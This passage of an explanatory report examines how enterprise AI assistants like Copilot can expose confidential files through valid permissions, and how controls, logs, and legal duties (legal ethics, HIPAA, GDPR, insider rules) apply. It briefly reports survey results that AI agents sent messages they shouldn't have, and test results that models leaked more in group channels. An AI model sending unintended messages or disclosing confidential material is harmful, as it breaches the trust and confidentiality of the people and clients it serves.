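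The approved list makes search worse for everyone, including staff who don't use Copilot. According to Microsoft's *Retirement of Restricted SharePoint Search* (2026), new customers could not turn it on after 31 July 2026, and it stops working on 31 January 2027. Microsoft will not transfer the settings to another control, so hidden sites may become searchable again if an organisation does nothing. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm of independent analysts, notes that replacing the list may also require extra licences.

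Restricted Content Discovery is the suggested replacement. Microsoft's *Restrict discovery of SharePoint sites and content* warns that a change can take more than a week to reach search on a site with over 500,000 items. The control doesn't cover personal OneDrive storage, and it doesn't stop Copilot from summarising a file that is already open. It originally left users' recently opened files searchable, but Microsoft (2026) announced an update to hide those too, due to finish in late September.

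Hiding sites makes Copilot's answers less complete, and Microsoft warns that overuse can make them inaccurate because Copilot has less material to draw on. Microsoft gives no figures for how many leaks this control prevents, but it tells administrators to check the audit records for hidden content that still appears in answers.

Syskit's *Oversharing and Microsoft 365 Copilot* argues that correct permissions are the only guarantee and that every other measure is a "band-aid" or a refinement. This criticism is fair where the permissions are wrong, but weaker for records that are open on purpose, such as a complaints register. Although Microsoft advises removing the temporary protection once the permissions are right, an organisation has good reason to keep it for such records.

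### Default labels and DLP rules

An organisation can require a sensitivity label on every new site, give new files a default label, and have software label content that it recognises. DLP rules can then act on these labels. Choosing the default is difficult. If the purchasing department's files all start as "Internal", the delivery dates get the same label as the plan to drop the gearbox supplier. If they all start as "Confidential" and a DLP rule stops Copilot from using confidential files, the purchasing manager can't use Copilot for the status update.

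DLP rules for Copilot also have gaps that matter to anyone writing a policy. Copilot doesn't use the content of a blocked file, but according to Microsoft it may still list the file in its citations. Brenda would learn a good deal just from seeing a title such as "Restructuring Final V3, Don't Share". The rules also don't cover calendar invitations or emails sent before 2025, or examine files that a user uploads with a request.

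Administrators can run a new rule in a simulation to see what it would block before switching it on. A change can take four hours to reach Copilot. The Copilot label bug is a reason to keep testing rules after they are switched on, preferably with a made-up confidential message in each important folder.

### A separate assistant for each matter

Giving each matter its own assistant or index keeps other matters out of the search, and out of the assistant's memory if that is also separate. Datatilsynet's report on its project with NTNU, *Copilot med personvernbriller på* (2024), recommends considering narrower tools of this kind, such as a chatbot restricted to carefully chosen and checked internal sources. A narrow tool has fewer purposes to assess. But users can no longer search across all their matters, and somebody has to keep each assistant's sources and membership up to date.

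Law firms have the most experience of separating matters, using ethical walls that keep particular lawyers away from particular clients' information. Harvey, a legal AI company, says that most firms combine conflict-checking software and document permissions with written notices and physical measures such as separate floors. In July 2026, Harvey launched a way to enforce these walls in its assistant, using policies from Intapp, whose software many large firms already use to check for conflicts (Harvey, 2026). Intapp argues that a firm relying on each AI tool's own controls would have to rebuild its walls in every tool. Intapp sells an alternative to this, but its argument is sound because separate copies of a policy can easily diverge.

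The walls in Harvey apply only when a user shares something. Harvey blocks the share and notifies the user if the recipient is on the wrong side of a wall, but the user can otherwise work normally. Harvey therefore checks who will receive the material, which ordinary permissions do not. This check would not stop a lawyer who properly works for two clients from using one client's facts in the other's draft. Preventing that would require separate sessions, as Sandhu proposed for consultants.

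### Limits in shared channels

An organisation can keep assistants out of channels with mixed membership, limit them to sources that every channel member may open, or let them draft messages but not post them. Igor Epshteyn, chief executive of the software company Coherent Solutions, recommends the last option in the Clutch report. It keeps much of the time saving but carries the same risk of confirmation fatigue as other approval requests.

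There is some evidence that such limits address a real problem. In Clutch's survey, 49% of employees said their agent had sent something it shouldn't have, such as an email. The figure doesn't show how many of those messages were confidential, or whether the employee would have caught the mistake in a draft. Most models in the MuPPET tests also leaked more in groups than in private, which is a reason to apply the strictest limits to group channels.

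### Logs of what was retrieved, and for whom

After a leak, an organisation can use a log to work out whom to warn and which permission to repair, though the log doesn't prevent the leak. For this, the log would have to record who asked, what for, which items the assistant retrieved and who could see the answer. Microsoft's tools cover part of this. Activity Explorer lets authorised staff review prompts, responses and web search terms. Another tool looks for patterns of inappropriate Copilot use and can automatically place users it flags as risky under stricter rules.

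Such a log is also a detailed record of people's working days. Norway bans employers from monitoring how staff use electronic equipment, unless the purpose is to administer the network or to detect or resolve security breaches. Datatilsynet concluded that Copilot's interaction log probably falls under this ban, because Copilot is built into the programs people use all day and the employer can search the log. The ban would not apply if only the employee could see the log. NTNU could not establish whether deleting the history as a user also deletes the copy that administrators see.

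Datatilsynet nevertheless considers checks on actual use necessary, because an employer can't fully control what its staff ask for. It adds that these checks need their own legal basis. An employer therefore has to decide what the log is for before turning it on. An employer that keeps a log to trace leaks would find it hard to justify using it to measure staff performance. The log also needs its own protection, because it gathers extracts from many confidential matters in one place.

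### Lawyers and ethical walls

Professional rules and legislation already cover much of what an access list leaves out. The American Bar Association publishes model rules that most US states have adopted in some form. Rule 1.6 forbids lawyers from revealing information about a client's representation unless the client gives informed consent, disclosure is implicitly authorised to carry out the work, or an exception applies. The rule also requires lawyers to make reasonable efforts to prevent unauthorised access to this information.

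The default is looser inside a firm, where colleagues may share client information unless the client has asked to confine it to particular lawyers, according to the official comment on the rule. Opening a file to the whole firm may therefore be a breach if the client has asked for such a limit. An ethical wall is stricter still, because the firm must deny the screened lawyer access to the matter's files. If that lawyer's permissions still allow access, that is evidence that the wall has failed.

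ABA Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies these duties to generative AI. Before entering client information into such a tool, lawyers must assess the risk that people inside or outside the firm will see it. The ABA is most concerned about tools that learn from what users enter. These tools might reveal a client's information to a colleague behind an ethical wall, or to one who uses it for another client without realising where it came from. Lawyers need the client's informed consent before using them, and standard wording in an engagement letter is not enough.

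A retrieval assistant can cause both of those leaks by searching the firm's files, without learning anything, so the opinion's reasoning also applies to it even though the opinion concentrates on a different mechanism. The law firm Katten notes that ABA opinions are persuasive but not binding. A valid permission is not a defence for the lawyer, and it helps to show reasonable efforts only if the firm set it in line with its clients' instructions and its ethical walls.

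### Health records and the minimum necessary

HIPAA's minimum-necessary rule requires a hospital to make reasonable efforts to use, disclose and request only the health information needed for the purpose. The hospital must identify which groups of staff need which categories of information and restrict their access accordingly.

Access permissions alone don't satisfy the duty to limit the use of patient records, because the limit also applies to each use. Staff may not use a patient's entire record unless the task specifically justifies it. For example, a billing clerk might have permission to open full records, and an assistant might include a patient's psychiatric history in a query about an invoice. The permission shows that the clerk's job sometimes requires full records, but it doesn't show that this invoice required the psychiatric history.

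The rule does not apply when a hospital discloses information to another provider for treatment, or when a provider requests it for treatment. Congress and the regulators did not want doctors to withhold something a colleague might need. An assistant that helps refer a patient to a specialist therefore has more freedom than one that helps with billing, even if both search the same records.

### Purpose and minimisation under the GDPR

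The purpose limitation principle in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which also applies in Norway, requires organisations to collect personal data for specific, stated purposes and not to process it further in ways incompatible with them. Under the data minimisation principle, the data must also be relevant and limited to what is necessary for those purposes.

Datatilsynet found both principles hard to follow with Copilot because, in practice, each user sets the purpose with every request. "Helping the user with their tasks" is too vague to count as a purpose. An employer has to name the task and the reason for it, then decide whether using Copilot changes which data the employer processes. For example, a university employee who handles master's applications by email needs only the application itself to check whether it is complete. Copilot may also draw on earlier applicants'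 emails to write a reply in the same style, and the university would have to justify that use separately.

Training people to restrict their searches may help, but Datatilsynet doubted that it would fully satisfy data minimisation. NTNU called it "utopian" to expect all of its users to follow such routines. Datatilsynet wanted Microsoft to let organisations exclude users' mailboxes, which was impossible at the time.

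Datatilsynet treats access control mainly as a security measure that protects confidentiality. Every use of personal data also needs a legal basis. An employee who asks Copilot to assess a colleague's behaviour may have permission to read every source, but Datatilsynet thought such a request would hardly ever have a valid legal basis.

AI assistants weaken the argument that exposed files are unlikely to cause harm because they are hard to find. At the University of Oslo, all employees could open job applicants' CVs and the hiring committee's assessments. When the university reported this to the regulator, Datatilsynet, it argued that harm was less likely because staff would have had to actively search for the files or come across them by chance. Datatilsynet accepts that this argument usually has some force, but says the position is different for an organisation that uses Copilot, because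 Copilot easily retrieves material from obscure places. In the regulator's experience, files stored where the wrong people can open them are very common.

### Inside information

The EU's Market Abuse Regulation covers information that is precise, not public, related to a company's securities and likely to affect their price significantly. Anyone who holds such information may disclose it only in the normal exercise of their work. In *Grøngaard and Bang* (2005), a case under the earlier directive, the EU's Court of Justice interpreted this exception to mean that the disclosure must be strictly necessary for that work. The court added that each further disclosure increases the risk of someone exploiting the information.

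This is a need-to-know rule, and a valid permission doesn't satisfy it. An analyst who learns of the Fabrikam acquisition from a badly placed file had no need to know about it and may not trade on the information. Companies must also keep a list of everyone who works for them and has access to inside information, recording why and when each person obtained it. Taken literally, this requirement would put the entire company on the list if a deal folder were open to all staff.

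The regulation's definition of inside information depends on the information itself, not on the document it came from. A conclusion that an assistant draws from several ordinary files could therefore be inside information although none of the files is, and the files' labels would not show this. Similarly, under the GDPR, Datatilsynet points out that predictions and assumptions about a person are personal data, even when they are wrong. Neither law contains a test that software could apply to decide when a combination qualifies, so a compliance officer would still have to recognise it.

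### What regulators and public bodies have concluded

Datatilsynet advised that Norwegian organisations can use Copilot, but only for selected roles and suitable tasks, and recommended introducing it in small, controlled steps. It generally ruled out tasks that centre on people or their personal data. NTNU concluded that it was not ready to introduce Copilot throughout the university, partly because its information was not in good enough order.

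Datatilsynet also found that NTNU's impact assessment did not meet the GDPR's requirements, because it covered Copilot as a whole instead of particular uses. The law usually requires an assessment before an organisation uses generative AI on personal data, although one assessment may cover several similar uses. Datatilsynet gives this advice through a programme whose conclusions are not binding decisions or prior approval, so following it gives an organisation a good argument that it complies with the law but does not guarantee that it does.

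Complying with data protection rules can involve a lot of paperwork. *Konsekvensanalyse vedrørende databeskyttelse* (2026), a Danish government assessment of Copilot by Økonomistyrelsen and Statens It, is 245 pages long, and its second version came twelve weeks after the first.

In the Netherlands, the justice ministry's vendor management office and SURF, the IT cooperative for education and research, reassessed Copilot in May 2026. *DPIA for Microsoft 365 Copilot Completed* (Kimmijser, 2026), written by Microsoft's own public sector lead, reports that four earlier high risks have been removed or reduced and that public bodies can continue to use Copilot responsibly. Two medium risks remain, which are inaccurate answers and the storage of diagnostic data for up to 18 months. The assessors also considered a filter meant to stop Copilot from judging employees from workplace messages. That addresses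 NTNU's worry about questions on a colleague's mood.

Neither of the remaining risks in the Dutch assessment concerns a colleague who finds something through a valid permission, probably because the assessment covers the product and each organisation is responsible for its own permissions.

### Restrict first, or correct what surfaces

The case for restricting access first, rather than correcting leaks afterwards, is that a disclosure cannot be undone. If an employee reads about her job in a restructuring file, the employer can block her access, but she still knows what it said. Correcting leaks also depends on someone reporting them. For personal data, the choice is already partly made, because an organisation that must carry out an impact assessment has to do so before it starts processing the data.

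Supporters of wide deployment can reply that a complete review never ends, because staff create new files and links every day. Administrators often overlook forgotten sites, which an assistant in daily use finds quickly. Waiting has risks too. Kimmijser warns that staff may bring their own AI tools, and an employee who pastes a contract into an unapproved service has taken it outside the company's controls. That risk is real, although Microsoft has an obvious interest in the argument.

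Microsoft's procedure is a compromise in which administrators hide the worst sites, deploy Copilot, repair the permissions and then remove the temporary protection. It keeps most of the assistant's usefulness if administrators can tell in advance which sites are the worst. With their reports, they can find a site with too many readers much more easily than one that has the right readers but combines matters that should be kept separate.

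The better choice depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A company can reasonably let an assistant search product manuals and project plans, and correct problems as they appear. For personnel files, investigations, health records and unannounced deals, it should restrict access first and accept weaker answers until someone has checked the permissions. Before extending the assistant to a new group, administrators could sign in with an ordinary employee's test account and ask about salaries, redundancies and acquisitions, as a curious colleague might. This test takes an afternoon and would expose a file like Brenda's before an employee does.
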